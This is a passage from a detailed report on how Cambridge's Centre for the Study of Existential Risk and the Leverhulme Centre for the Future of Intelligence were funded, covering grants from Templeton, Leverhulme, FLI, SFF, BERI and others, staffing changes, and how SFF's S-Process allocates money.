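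The project had three strands. In the first, researchers in forecasting and modelling were to build tools for predicting global risks and the connections between them. The second was meant to produce practical policy proposals, designed with the people who might carry them out, and the third to build a community of officials, companies and others able to use the research. TWCF expected academic papers, policy reports, two books and material for the wider public.

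CSER recruited three people for the project in early 2020, none of them a philosopher. Lara Mani, who had a doctorate in geoscience, was to find out which ways of communicating global risks lead people to act. Clarissa Rios Rojas, a molecular biologist who had worked on international security in Geneva, took the public policy post. Catherine Richards, an engineer, became Rees's part-time research assistant while she finished her doctorate. In 2016 Ó hÉigeartaigh had predicted a move towards the sciences, and it happened with money from the same funder that had paid for so much philosophy. The earlier emphasis on philosophy was therefore probably due largely to who worked at CSER at the time, whatever TWCF's preferences were.

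There was no full-time appointment for forecasting and modelling. CSER may have planned to rely on researchers such as Kemp, whose salaries came from elsewhere. It was also recruiting up to four more researchers at the time on a separate grant that ran until August 2024. CSER had once depended on Templeton's money, but by 2020 the Templeton project depended on other funders.

CSER's project page lists work connected with each strand. Richards and two colleagues estimated the food shortages and deaths that runaway global warming might cause. Kemp helped prepare a report on emerging technologies and public health for the World Health Organization. Rios Rojas and colleagues proposed better ways for scientists to advise international bodies on catastrophic risks.

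For her doctorate, Mani had developed video games that taught people about volcanic risk in the Eastern Caribbean. La Soufrière, on the island of St Vincent, began to erupt at the end of her first year at CSER, which gave her an unexpected chance to study a real emergency. She and several co-authors evaluated how well the authorities had communicated with the public during the crisis. The eruption was a much more limited disaster than human extinction, but it provided evidence about how people respond to warnings, which is difficult to get for a catastrophe that has never happened.

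The list is too broad to show what TWCF paid for. It includes a feasibility study on growing spirulina (an edible blue-green alga) in Iceland and tips for overcoming language barriers in science. Researchers with several sources of support may well link the same paper to more than one project. The total is therefore a generous estimate of what the $1.6 million bought, especially as two of the three new staff had only just arrived when the Covid-19 pandemic began and the third started that March.

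### After November 2022

TWCF does not appear to have made a third grant to CSER. It has given no public reason, and nobody may have applied. The post in public policy was due to end with the grant, and Rios Rojas's later employment is not clear from CSER's reports. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* names Mani as a research associate, but the page is undated and may predate the end of the grant, because it does not list Matthew Connelly, who became CSER's director in July 2023.

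The end of the TWCF grant in 2022 was less dangerous for CSER than the 2018 deadline, when nearly all its funding was due to run out in the same month. CSER stood to lose about $535,000 a year and perhaps three posts, but other grants had up to two years left. CSER's *Fundraising Success*, which announced the money for 2019 to 2024, thanks ten donors by name, including TWCF.

CSER still had to find money for its leadership. FLI's money for Connelly's post arrived in the year or so before he started, around the time the Templeton grant ended. It paid for the sort of core post that Ó hÉigeartaigh had struggled to fund in 2016, so it did not replace the Templeton grant, which had paid for research on volcanoes, food and public policy.

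## The Leverhulme Trust's £10 million for the Centre for the Future of Intelligence

In December 2015, two months after CSER's first Templeton grant began, the University of Cambridge announced that the Leverhulme Trust would give it £10 million for research on the future of AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, had helped develop the proposal, but the money was for a new centre, CFI. The grant came to £1 million a year for ten years, while Templeton was paying CSER roughly £600,000 a year for three years.

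### The Trust and its new scheme

The Leverhulme Trust's wealth comes from William Lever, the first Viscount Leverhulme, who died in 1925 and left part of his shares in Lever Brothers, the soap company, to support certain trade charities and scholarships for research and education. The shares later became a holding in Unilever. The trust's *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements 2021* (2021) lists funds of £3.58 billion. According to the Charity Commission's *The Leverhulme Trust*, all of the trust's 2024 income of £103.7 million came from investments. Unlike CSER's seed money, CFI's main funding therefore did not depend on a living donor's continuing interest in AI.

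The Leverhulme Trust does not fund medical research, which has other large funders, but otherwise lets applicants choose their subjects. It asks academics to review the proposals. According to its *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements 2024* (2024), the Trust looks for original work that will interest people outside a single field, and it particularly welcomes applicants who take "appropriate risks" and cross disciplinary boundaries. These criteria would have suited Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose failed European bid did not fit into the traditional disciplines.

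The Trust had also begun to make much larger grants. Its annual spending grew from about £12.6 million in 1996 to just over £50 million in 2013, according to its *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements 2023* (2023), and it awarded some £110 million in 2015. In December 2014 it announced a competition for research centres, each eligible for up to £10 million over ten years. The Trust's *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015) called for "bold, 'disruptive' thinking" that could produce a step-change in a field and transform understanding of a topic that matters to society.

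Each British university could lead only one bid. Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), a blog post by a university research officer, describes how one university chose its bid. It received ten proposals, and a panel from across its faculties struggled to compare them using guidelines the officer considered scant. When one academic asked what "disruptive thinking" meant, the officer rang the Trust, whose staff seemed surprised by the question but explained that they meant something out of the ordinary that would change how people think and work. The officer resented doing the funder's selection for it, but also thought the competition had started ten collaborations that might produce results even without the money.

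Cambridge does not seem to have published how it chose its bid. Since it could submit only one, it must have preferred a proposal on the future of AI to whatever its other departments put forward. The university had announced CSER three years earlier without giving it any money for salaries, but by 2015 it was willing to enter a closely related project in a £10 million competition.

The Trust chose four centres: CFI, one for forensic science at Dundee, one for the design of new materials at Liverpool and one for climate change mitigation at Sheffield (Leverhulme Trust, 2016). The University of Cambridge's announcement called its grant "unprecedented", though the other three universities could each receive as much.

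### What the money could pay for

Universities' guidance on later rounds gives the fullest account of the scheme's terms, though the 2015 terms may have differed in detail. C2D3's *Restricted Call*, a notice from Cambridge's centre for data-driven research, describes funding of up to £1 million a year for five to ten years. A named director must provide intellectual leadership and ensure that the centre carries out the research it promised. The proposed centre must not duplicate existing work on a similar scale.

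The grant pays for very little of the time of academics who already have university jobs. According to the University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing* (2026), which draws on earlier rounds, a centre's leaders can claim the cost of replacing up to a third of their teaching for three years. Their university has to give them any further time they need over the remaining seven years, and other senior academics on the project get no teaching replacement. Universities that won grants have also offered extras such as doctoral studentships. Glasgow suggests one studentship for every £1 million of grant and warns its departments to expect a loss.

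CFI's directors in 2015 were two Cambridge professors, so these terms would have made the university a substantial contributor. At the 2019 rates, overheads for ten office-based researchers would have added almost £660,000 a year to the university's calculated costs if they had all worked in Cambridge. The Leverhulme Trust acknowledges that a government fund contributes towards overheads. Public documents do not make clear whether Cambridge promised CFI any studentships or cash as part of its bid.

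The Trust requires a report every year and another at the end. It grades the final reports and compares the results with the ambitions in the original application. This gives the holder of a ten-year grant some reason to stay fairly close to the proposal, although the Trust sets no numerical targets. There seems to be no public record of a mid-term review for CFI, though one would be a natural precaution for a grant this long.

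### Why it was not an endowment

The Leverhulme Trust gave CFI the £10 million as a grant to spend over ten years, not as capital to invest. Price, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, called it "core funding" and gave its length as ten years. Some descriptions of CFI wrongly list the money as an endowment, which makes the centre look much more secure than it was.

If Cambridge had invested the £10 million and paid out 4 per cent a year, CFI would have had £400,000 a year to spend indefinitely. Spending £1 million a year would have required an endowment of £25 million. The Leverhulme Trust withdraws only 3 per cent a year from its own endowment. By spending the grant itself, CFI could employ far more people than an endowment of the same size would have supported, but only until the money ran out.

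Inflation also reduced what the grant could buy. British consumer prices rose by more than a third over the decade, and salaries rose too. If the Trust paid £1 million every year, the last payment was worth less than £750,000 at the prices of the first year. The Trust may have paid more in the later years, but the payment schedule is not public.

Even so, ten years was a very long time by the field's standards. CFI could offer researchers longer contracts than CSER could, or at least a reasonable hope of renewal. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) stressed in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that the new centre would help make this an area where talented people could expect lasting careers. He added that the founders would try to raise longer-term funding on top of the grant.

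### How CFI grew out of CSER

CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) credits the proposal to CSER and CRASSH, the humanities centre that hosted it, and says CFI would be "a stand-alone centre" that worked closely with CSER. Price was to direct CFI, with Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who specialised in machine learning, as his deputy. Price said they could not have put together such an ambitious bid across four universities without CRASSH.

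In January 2015, a few weeks after the Trust opened its competition, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, which produced a research agenda. Ó hÉigeartaigh described CFI as building on that agenda. The safe and beneficial development of AI over the long term would be "at its core", but the centre would also study nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons, and its remit would be broader than CSER's work on catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence.

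The competition's rules may explain why they proposed a new centre instead of asking for £10 million for CSER, though neither Price nor Ó hÉigeartaigh seems to have given a reason in public. According to Fundermental, a proposed centre had to be so new that no equivalent existed anywhere in the world. CSER already existed, and most of its subjects had nothing to do with AI. A new centre with a wider view of AI was easier to present as original.

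FHI could have been a more serious obstacle. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) calls FHI the world's largest research institute working on the long-term prospect of machines more intelligent than humans. A sceptical reviewer might have asked why the Trust should pay Cambridge to start another. The applicants could count FHI's experience in their favour by making Oxford a partner and Bostrom the leader of its part of the work. But they had worked with FHI since 2012, so they may have included it without any such calculation.

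The separation had some disadvantages for CSER. Its executive director had spent part of his time on the proposal, and in the summer of 2016 CSER still lacked administrators. CFI, meanwhile, appointed a full executive director before it opened. The University of Cambridge's *Award winning writer will oversee Artificial Intelligence research collaboration* (2016) announced in July that Stephen Cave would take the job. The Leverhulme money was for CFI's research, so CSER could hardly use it to hire its own staff, though CSER presumably gained from having more colleagues nearby.

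CFI opened in October 2016. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected most of the research posts to begin the following April, sixteen months after the announcement.

### Four universities and ten researchers

Bostrom led the centre's work at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the grant to create about ten postdoctoral posts at these partner universities, at Cambridge "and elsewhere".

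Nobody appears to have published how the universities divided the money. Bostrom said it would allow FHI to "significantly further scale up our own research", so Oxford evidently expected a meaningful share. An equal division would have given each university £250,000 a year, but Cambridge almost certainly received more, because it had the executive director and most of the administration. According to Price, most projects involved more than one university or had other outside partners, so the division may have changed as projects began and ended.

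Ten postdoctoral researchers at the £56,000 direct cost used earlier would have cost about £560,000 a year. That would have left about £440,000 of an average year's funding for the executive director, administrators, teaching replacement, travel and events. CFI could therefore pay the costs of running a centre, which CSER's research grants mostly excluded.

The fall in the pound made the Berkeley researchers, whose salaries were fixed in dollars, over 20 per cent more expensive. The grant was worth just over $15 million when the Trust awarded it, but about $12 million by the time CFI opened, a few months after the Brexit referendum. The British universities did not have this problem with their own staff.

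Oxford is no longer listed as a partner. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *About the project* names only Imperial and Berkeley as "spokes", as did the University of Cambridge's page for prospective donors in September 2026. The most likely explanation is that Oxford closed FHI in 2024, but this is not quite complete, because Price had named the Oxford Martin School as the partner, and the School remained open after FHI closed. There seems to have been no announcement of Oxford's departure and no public account of what happened to any money still due to it.

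### From value alignment to narratives and justice

Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned three themes when the university announced the centre: different kinds of intelligence, the responsible development of technology, and autonomous weapons and drones. CFI's early research was wider. Price described ten interdisciplinary projects. One technical subject was value alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what people actually want. Another was how to make machine learning systems fair and their decisions understandable to humans. Other projects concerned the effects of AI on democracy and the stories people tell about intelligent machines.

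Price also meant the projects to build a new community. He called them its "root structure", because each would bring in researchers from a field that had paid little attention to AI. This helps to explain why a centre with about ten postdoctoral posts had ten projects. One researcher per subject is not many for solving value alignment, but the arrangement makes more sense if each researcher is also supposed to interest a whole department in the problem.

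CFI later grouped its work into five programmes called "AI: Futures and Responsibility", "AI: Trust and Society", "Kinds of Intelligence", "AI: Narrative and Justice", and "Philosophy and Ethics of AI". "Kinds of Intelligence" kept the name of one of the original themes. In 2019 CFI launched the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI systems took tests that researchers ordinarily use to study animal intelligence. The competition suited a centre for the study of intelligence, but CSER would have had difficulty justifying it because its connection with catastrophe is remote.

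Over time CFI gave more attention to the harm that AI already does. In January 2016 the Leverhulme Trust expected it to develop a new field studying the "long-term impacts" of AI. By the early 2020s CFI staff were leading large projects on racial bias, gender and social justice. The donors' page now includes "AI-amplified injustice" and the effects of AI on the natural environment, although it still covers the long term.

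This change is easy to exaggerate. The founders had promised from the beginning that the centre would be broader than CSER, and the narratives and democracy projects were among Price's original ten. AI research also had more to study by then. In 2015 people could mostly only speculate about the social effects of AI, but a few years later researchers could study algorithms that hospitals and social media companies used. Still, anyone who supported the centre in 2015 because Bostrom and Russell were worried about superintelligence might have expected its later work to cover the subject more than it did.

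CFI's website and the donors' page still quote Stephen Hawking's view that AI would probably be either the best or the worst event in human history. The university used the same line in its 2015 announcement.

### The funders that followed

The Leverhulme Trust thinks its grants to research centres help them attract money from others. CFI did find other supporters, though the two best documented paid for particular projects.

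| Funder | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme Trust | £10 million | Ten years from the mid-2010s | Core funding and research at four universities |
| Christina Gaw | Not published | September 2020 to September 2022 | Gender and technology |
| Stiftung Mercator | Nearly €2 million for CFI and its partners | Five years from 2022 | Design of fairer AI |

Christina Gaw, a private donor, funded a project that CFI ran with Cambridge's Centre for Gender Studies. The Centre for Gender Studies' *Gender & Technology Research Project* lists Jude Browne as principal investigator and Cave as the other leader. Gaw's gift supported two postdoctoral researchers, Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth, in posts named after her. They studied how AI affects women and men differently and tried to turn academic theory about this into methods technology companies could use.

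Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, made a much larger award of €3.8 million to a joint project of the universities of Bonn and Cambridge, which the University of Bonn (2022) announced in February 2022. Markus Gabriel, a philosopher at Bonn, led the project with Cave. The University of Cambridge put CFI's part at nearly €2 million. The researchers planned to work with the AI industry on design principles that prevent discrimination, and to produce toolkits and training for developers. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Desirable Digitalisation*, the project began while the European Commission was negotiating its AI Act, which would require developers to assess some systems for their effects on people's rights. Developers would therefore have a practical reason to want the toolkits.

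The University of Bonn's *What does artificial intelligence do to us* gives the length of the grant as five years, so CFI's part was worth about €400,000 a year, or around £330,000 at the exchange rate of early 2022. This was a third of the average annual Leverhulme payment, and it was for a specific project. It could keep several researchers employed after the Leverhulme grant ended, but if the five years began in early 2022, it would run out in early 2027.

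The Leverhulme grant may have helped to attract this money, as the Trust hoped it would. Cave, who helped to lead both projects, had come to Cambridge to run the centre that Leverhulme was funding. Without CFI, the two funders probably would not have supported quite the same work. But AI ethics became fashionable among foundations in these years, and Cambridge might have found money for it anyway.

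Less is public about funding from companies and research councils. CFI has described its links with industry as close and seeks partnerships with companies, but does not name any corporate donors on its general pages. The University of Cambridge's *Currently Active Grants in AHSS*, a list for the arts, humanities and social sciences that was online in November 2026, includes two grants to CSER researchers but none to CFI. This is weak evidence that CFI had no current grants, because the university presents the list as only a sample and it does not include the Mercator grant, which should still have been running.

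### The end of the ten years

The Leverhulme grant's exact end date is not public. Ten years would end in December 2025 if counted from the announcement, or in October 2026 if counted from the opening. If the grant began when most of the researchers were due to start, it could last until spring 2027.

CFI may also have received an extension, though there appears to be no announcement of one. The Trust set aside up to £10 million to help grant holders with extra costs during the Covid-19 pandemic and had committed £5.3 million of it by the end of 2021, but its annual report for that year did not list the recipients. Even without extra money, universities often ask a funder for more time to spend what is left of a grant. The words "Funded by the Leverhulme Trust" appear on CFI's website, but the page is undated, so they do not show whether the grant was extended.

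In March 2025 the Trust agreed to fund more research on AI, but at a new centre. The proposal, on the interactions between human life and artificial intelligence, was one of three chosen in its latest competition. When CFI applied in 2015, it could plausibly promise to create a field. Ten years later many more groups were working on AI and society, and a proposal to continue CFI would have had to explain why an established centre still needed money intended for new ones.

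Cambridge could apply again. Times Higher Education's *£100 million investment ‘shows confidence’ in blue-sky research* reports that the Trust will mark its centenary by spending £50 million on more centres, with up to £10 million for each, which would pay for at least five. According to the University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027*, the competition opens in February 2027 with a first deadline in June, and the Trust does not plan to restrict the subjects. The previous competition was for research led by the arts, humanities and social sciences, as Bournemouth University told its staff in 2024.

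But a new Leverhulme grant would probably come too late to prevent a gap. In the 2024 competition, the Trust made its decisions nine months after the first deadline. On the same schedule, applicants in 2027 would not know the result until early 2028. Each university may again lead only one bid, so a successor to CFI would also have to win Cambridge's support over other proposals from the university. Cambridge already won a second centre under the scheme in 2021, the Leverhulme Centre for Life in the Universe.

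CFI was still operating in 2026 as part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, but its size is hard to establish. The institute's *People* page listed 53 people in May 2026, and its *Academic staff* page listed 27 academics. Both numbers cover the whole institute, including CSER, so CFI must have had considerably fewer than 27 of the listed academics. These figures don't show whether CFI had grown or shrunk as the Leverhulme money ran down.

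By then CFI had a new executive director, Rachel Adams, who founded and leads the Global Centre on AI Governance, a research organisation that works on fairer ways to use and regulate AI. According to Globethics' *Rachel Adams*, she helped to lead the drafting of the African Union's strategy on AI and wrote *The New Empire of AI*, a book about global inequality. Her interests are close to those of CFI's later programmes and further from the worries about superintelligence that had brought Price and Tallinn together.

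Cave remained academic director and was also co-director of the wider institute. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams* describes the new director as a research professor but does not name a funder for her post or give an end date.

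## Grants from technology donors through intermediary funds

Donors from the technology industry gave to the Cambridge centres mainly through three non-profits: the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). Templeton and Leverhulme, both endowed charities, dealt directly with the University of Cambridge. The grants from technology donors were smaller than Templeton's, but several were not tied to a particular research project, and one paid for CSER's director.

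### The Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI strategy

Tallinn co-founded both FLI and CSER. In January 2015 FLI held the conference in Puerto Rico that later influenced the plans for CFI. Soon afterwards Elon Musk promised FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and FLI set aside about $6 million of it for an open competition. Reviewers and a panel chose 37 of the nearly 300 teams that applied, over two rounds. The largest award was $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015).

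The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists the grant under Nick Bostrom's name at Oxford, but the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) describes it as a joint award to CSER and Bostrom's institute, FHI. How they divided it does not seem to be public. Oxford probably got the larger part, since Bostrom held the grant and the University of Oxford expected FHI to grow as a result (*Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015).

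The new centre was meant to develop policies for governments and companies before anyone built AI that exceeded human abilities. In his proposal, Bostrom compared AI with nuclear fission, where policy had often come after the technology, and argued that some safety strategies might take decades to put into practice. The Future of Life Institute later called the centre the Strategic AI Research Centre. It was separate from CFI, although several people were involved in both.

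FLI capped universities' overhead charges at 15 per cent. If that meant 15 per cent of direct costs, the postdoctoral researcher in the earlier example would have brought Cambridge £8,400 a year towards overheads of more than £87,000. Some applicants were unsure whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their universities.

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to Musk's funding for the competition and explained why in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). One of its staff had read the first-round applications with the help of Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser and now the head of Anthropic, and concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals without funding. Musk had also required FLI to spend his money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. This made it almost impossible to use the full budget if any winning projects lasted only one or two years. Open Philanthropy's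 contribution avoided this problem.

Open Philanthropy's money therefore reached CSER indirectly, at least on paper, and CSER named both funders in its announcement. The amount depends on the accounting method. Open Philanthropy supplied about a sixth of the competition's money, and a sixth of the centre's grant would be $250,000, divided between two universities. But Open Philanthropy meant to pay for proposals that Musk's money would not have covered. If the panel ranked the centre near the top, Musk's money would have covered it anyway, and Open Philanthropy's money made another project possible instead. Open Philanthropy cannot have paid for the whole centre, because its contribution was smaller than the centre's grant.

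FLI also gave CSER the supplementary grant for its first conference in 2016. The size of that grant does not seem to be public.

### How SFF's recommenders decide

SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications, asks a changing group of assessors to evaluate them, and recommends grants that its donors then pay. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI, which had received the money from Tallinn. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI at Berkeley, co-founded BERI and then set up SFF with Tallinn's support.

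Critch also helped develop SFF's method of choosing grants, the S-Process, short for "simulation process". Tallinn, sometimes with advice from other donors, picks the assessors, whom SFF calls recommenders. SFF had six recommenders in the first half of 2021, when CSER won its largest SFF grant, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1-process recommendations announcement* (2021).

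For each application, a recommender estimates how much good another dollar would do at each grant size. This estimate, called a marginal utility function, normally falls as the grant grows. The first $50,000 might keep a researcher in a job, while the fourth $50,000 might pay for a nicer conference. The recommenders discuss their estimates and can revise them. SFF then simulates what would happen if the donor gave each recommender a share of the money. In a simplified version, the recommenders take turns giving a small amount to the application where they think it would do the most good, given what the others have already contributed.

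Suppose there are two recommenders and three applications, and they give the first dollar for each application these values:

| Application | Recommender A | Recommender B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research centre | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Laboratory | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Workshop | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose each value falls steadily and reaches zero once the applicant has $200,000. A committee that averaged the scores would fund the workshop first. But if each recommender has $60,000 to give away, A will give all of it to the research centre, because A values even the last dollar given to the centre at 7 and the first dollar to the workshop at only 6. B gives everything to the laboratory for the same reason. The workshop gets nothing, although it is the only application that both of them like. With $100,000 each, they would each give $80,000 to their favourite before splitting the rest between it and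 the workshop.

The donor can change each recommender's share of the money to see how the grants would differ. When two recommenders like the same application, the first one's money may be enough for it, so the second can fund another. The final recommendations come from these simulations and the discussions around them.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) deliberately favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everybody agrees on, according to its *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021). This probably helps unusual applicants, who often do badly in committees because somebody objects to them. CSER's founders, whose first European bid had failed partly because it belonged to no discipline, might have welcomed such a procedure in 2013. But SFF's process also makes the money hard to plan around, because the recommenders change from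 round to round and an applicant with one enthusiastic supporter in the spring may have none in the autumn.

### What SFF and BERI gave

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a list of its recommendations, which includes six for work at the two Cambridge centres.

| Round | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2019 | CSER | $40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | CSER | $50,000 |
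| First half of 2020 | BERI, for its work with CSER | $20,000 |
| First half of 2021 | CSER | $145,000 |
| First half of 2021 | BERI, for its work with CSER | $37,000 |
| 2024 | AI: Futures and Responsibility | $280,000 |

These are recommendations, and SFF warns that a few may fall through for practical reasons. If they all went ahead, CSER received $235,000 directly and up to $57,000 worth of help through BERI. The 2021 grant was worth a little over £100,000, which would have covered the direct costs of two postdoctoral researchers for most of a year. The second Templeton grant, which was running at the time, brought in about $535,000 a year.

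SFF's grants were more useful to CSER than their size suggests because they were for general support. CSER could spend them on whatever it needed, including the administrators and short-notice workshops that Ó hÉigeartaigh had been unable to fund in 2016.

BERI's main strategy is to offer free services to university groups that work on existential risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants*. It provides this help instead of cash. For example, if a research centre needs an editor for a month, a group like BERI can pay one while the university is still preparing to advertise the job. BERI therefore chooses which groups to work with more than which research projects to support. The $57,000 presumably stayed in BERI's accounts and would not appear in Cambridge's income, though CSER benefited from it.

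Tallinn had co-founded CSER, but he does not seem to have used SFF to favour it. In the same 2021 round, the fund recommended $478,000 of his money for BERI's work with FHI, thirteen times as much as for BERI's work with CSER. It also recommended more for two other recipients than for CSER: $1 million for David Krueger, who was starting an AI safety laboratory in another part of Cambridge, and $171,000 for the parliamentary group for future generations, which contributors to CSER's conference volume had helped to launch.

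AI: Futures and Responsibility, which received the 2024 grant, is one of CFI's research programmes, but CSER has also recruited for it. CSER advertised a post in the programme's team, *Research Associate in AI risk and foresight (Fixed Term)*. The team studies the malicious use of AI and ways of anticipating AI's long-term effects. Because both centres are involved, the $280,000 cannot be assigned to either one. It is the only SFF grant with a clear connection to CFI.

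The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* showed other donors how much more money the applicants could use. It lists another $80,000 that the University of Cambridge would have received if donors had added $5 million to the round, and $140,000 if they had added $10 million. The money would presumably have gone to the same programme, the only one at the university with a grant in that round. The recommenders evidently thought the programme could still use more money, but that most of an extra $10 million would do more good elsewhere.

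Neither centre appears in SFF's lists for 2025 or 2026, though SFF expected to distribute $63.64 million through its main round in 2026. The centres may not have applied, but a large increase in money for the field did not bring them more through SFF.

### A million dollars for CSER's director

FLI's $1 million recommendation was the largest known grant to CSER from a technology donor or an intermediary fund, unless CSER received most of the 2015 money. Spread over the five years of the director's post, it comes to $200,000 a year, or about £160,000 at the mid-2023 exchange rate. That would probably cover a professor's salary and the employer's pension and national insurance contributions, but not the university's overheads as well. FLI wrote only that its support had paid for the post "in particular", so some of the money may have gone to other things.

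FLI most likely made one grant of $1 million, awarding it in 2022 and publishing the entry a year later, once CSER had found its director. The entry, dated July 2023, credits the director's post to support "over the last year", which could mean that an earlier grant had paid for the director and the $1 million was a new award. But the Future of Life Institute's *2022 Grants* includes the same entry, and its *2022 Annual Report* lists a single grant of $1 million to Cambridge. FLI had supported CSER before, through the 2015 competition, the 2016 conference and a contribution to the 2019 funding package, but there is no sign of an earlier grant for this post.

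Most of the million probably came from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In 2021 he gave FLI what it calls a "large and unconditional" donation, part of which serves as an endowment. FLI did not give the amount in its annual report. Its total income in 2022 was only about $10,000, so it must have paid for that year's grants from money it already had. Because the gift was unconditional, Buterin may not have known anything about CSER.

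The entry also lists CSER's achievements in 2022, such as 24 publications and advice to the UN Secretary-General and several governments. These predate Connelly's arrival, so they are not results of having a full-time director, though they may explain why FLI thought CSER deserved one.

Connelly was a historian at Columbia University who studied state secrecy and had run a research programme there on planetary threats. He had also advised the US government on long-range risks to infrastructure. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announced his appointment in May 2023 (*CSER new Director*, 2023). He took over in July from Ó hÉigeartaigh, the interim director, who wanted to concentrate on AI.

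He stayed for about a year and a half of the five years. By November 2024 CSER was advertising for a successor, because Columbia had offered him the job of vice dean for AI initiatives. He remained on CSER's advisory board. According to CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), the new appointment was initially for one year, full-time or part-time, and could be a secondment from another university. CSER wanted to use the year to make a case for a permanent post, which would depend on the success of its new master's degree in global risk.

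It is not clear why CSER offered only one year if FLI had paid for five. If CSER had budgeted the whole $1 million evenly for the post over five years, about $700,000 would have been left when Connelly departed. FLI might have tied the money to him, or CSER might have needed some of it for other staff. CSER may also have kept the money and preferred a short appointment so that it could offer a permanent post later. Neither FLI nor CSER seems to have explained what happened to the balance.

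CSER appointed Sonja Amadae, a political scientist at the University of Helsinki who works on nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. She joined in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. That page still describes her as tenured at Helsinki, so she may be on secondment. The institute's *Professor S. M. Amadae* lists her as director in 2026, so her appointment has probably lasted longer than the first year. Neither page names a funder or indicates whether the post has become permanent.

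The grant still had one useful result that may outlast it. While Connelly was director, he and Rees began discussing with the donor Carl Feinberg how best to support CSER. According to the University of Cambridge, these talks led to a multi-million-dollar endowment for a professorship of global risk at the centre. Feinberg admired Rees and might have given the money anyway. But Rees was in his eighties by then, and a donor considering endowing a chair will probably want to meet the centre's director. If Connelly made even a modest difference to the decision, FLI's money was well spent.

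### The same donors under several names

CSER's supporters include Tallinn and three organisations linked to him: FLI, SFF and BERI. Tallinn co-founded CSER and FLI, and in 2022 he was one of five members of FLI's board. He is the named donor for the SFF recommendations in the table from 2020 onwards. SFF paid the two 2019 grants from its own charitable account, which it had started with money he had given to BERI.

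Tallinn gave money to BERI, BERI gave money to SFF, and SFF then recommended that Tallinn give money to BERI for its work with CSER. In 2024 SFF also recommended that Tallinn give $27,000 to History Lab, Connelly's research project at Columbia.

Under the S-Process, Tallinn's grants depend partly on other people's judgement. SFF publishes his priorities, but the recommenders can and sometimes do support applications outside them. His grants to CSER were also smaller than one would expect if he alone were deciding. But he helps to choose the recommenders, and CSER would struggle to get SFF grants if he lost interest in the whole field. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, was the other donor in the first round of 2021. He contributed to BERI's work with FHI but is not listed as giving anything to CSER.

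Musk and Buterin widened the range of donors with money that was not Tallinn's, although both gave through FLI, which he had helped to found. There seems to be no public record of whether he took part in FLI's decisions about CSER or left them to the rest of the board.

Daniel Dewey, who helped to administer the 2015 competition, was a researcher at FHI, which led the centre that won the largest grant. He was also a friend of Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI and took part in Open Philanthropy's decision to contribute. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this and thought the panel had judged the proposals on their quality. The panel may well have done so, since few other groups could have proposed such a centre at the time. But applicants without connections to FHI might reasonably have wanted organisers who were more independent of the winners.

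### Other money from Open Philanthropy

No direct grant from Open Philanthropy to CSER or CFI has come to light, though one may exist. Open Philanthropy did fund other Cambridge organisations whose names are easy to confuse with CSER's. It recommended $509,543 for the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative, which ran a summer research programme for students, and later £661,720 for a similar fellowship at the Existential Risk Alliance. Together the two grants were worth about $1.3 million, more than twice what SFF recommended for work at CSER and CFI. They may have helped the centres indirectly by bringing students interested in the subject to Cambridge, but they did not pay the centres' staff.

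CSER also received some funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants on behalf of donors in the effective altruism movement. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) records $6,917 for a research assistant to Shahar Avin and Jess Whittlestone, who worked on AI at CSER. Tallinn supported the fund too, and SFF recommended $675,000 of his money for it in the first half of 2021.

Open Philanthropy and SFF used to get most of their money from different donors. In 2026, Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation is Open Philanthropy's largest donor, joined Tallinn in funding many of SFF's grants. Several organisations in that year's round received more from Moskovitz than from Tallinn. Some of the money in any further SFF grant to CSER or CFI may therefore come from Moskovitz.

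## Matched funding and permanent posts from Cambridge itself

In March 2018 the Isaac Newton Trust, a charity that supports research at Cambridge, agreed to help pay three CSER researchers for five years. CSER's first Templeton grant then had six months left. The Trust's £668,145 was little more than a third of what Templeton had given, but it lasted two years longer and came from inside Cambridge. The university later made CSER part of a larger institute and gave it a master's course and teaching posts, although it advertised those posts as temporary.

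### Where the Trust's money came from

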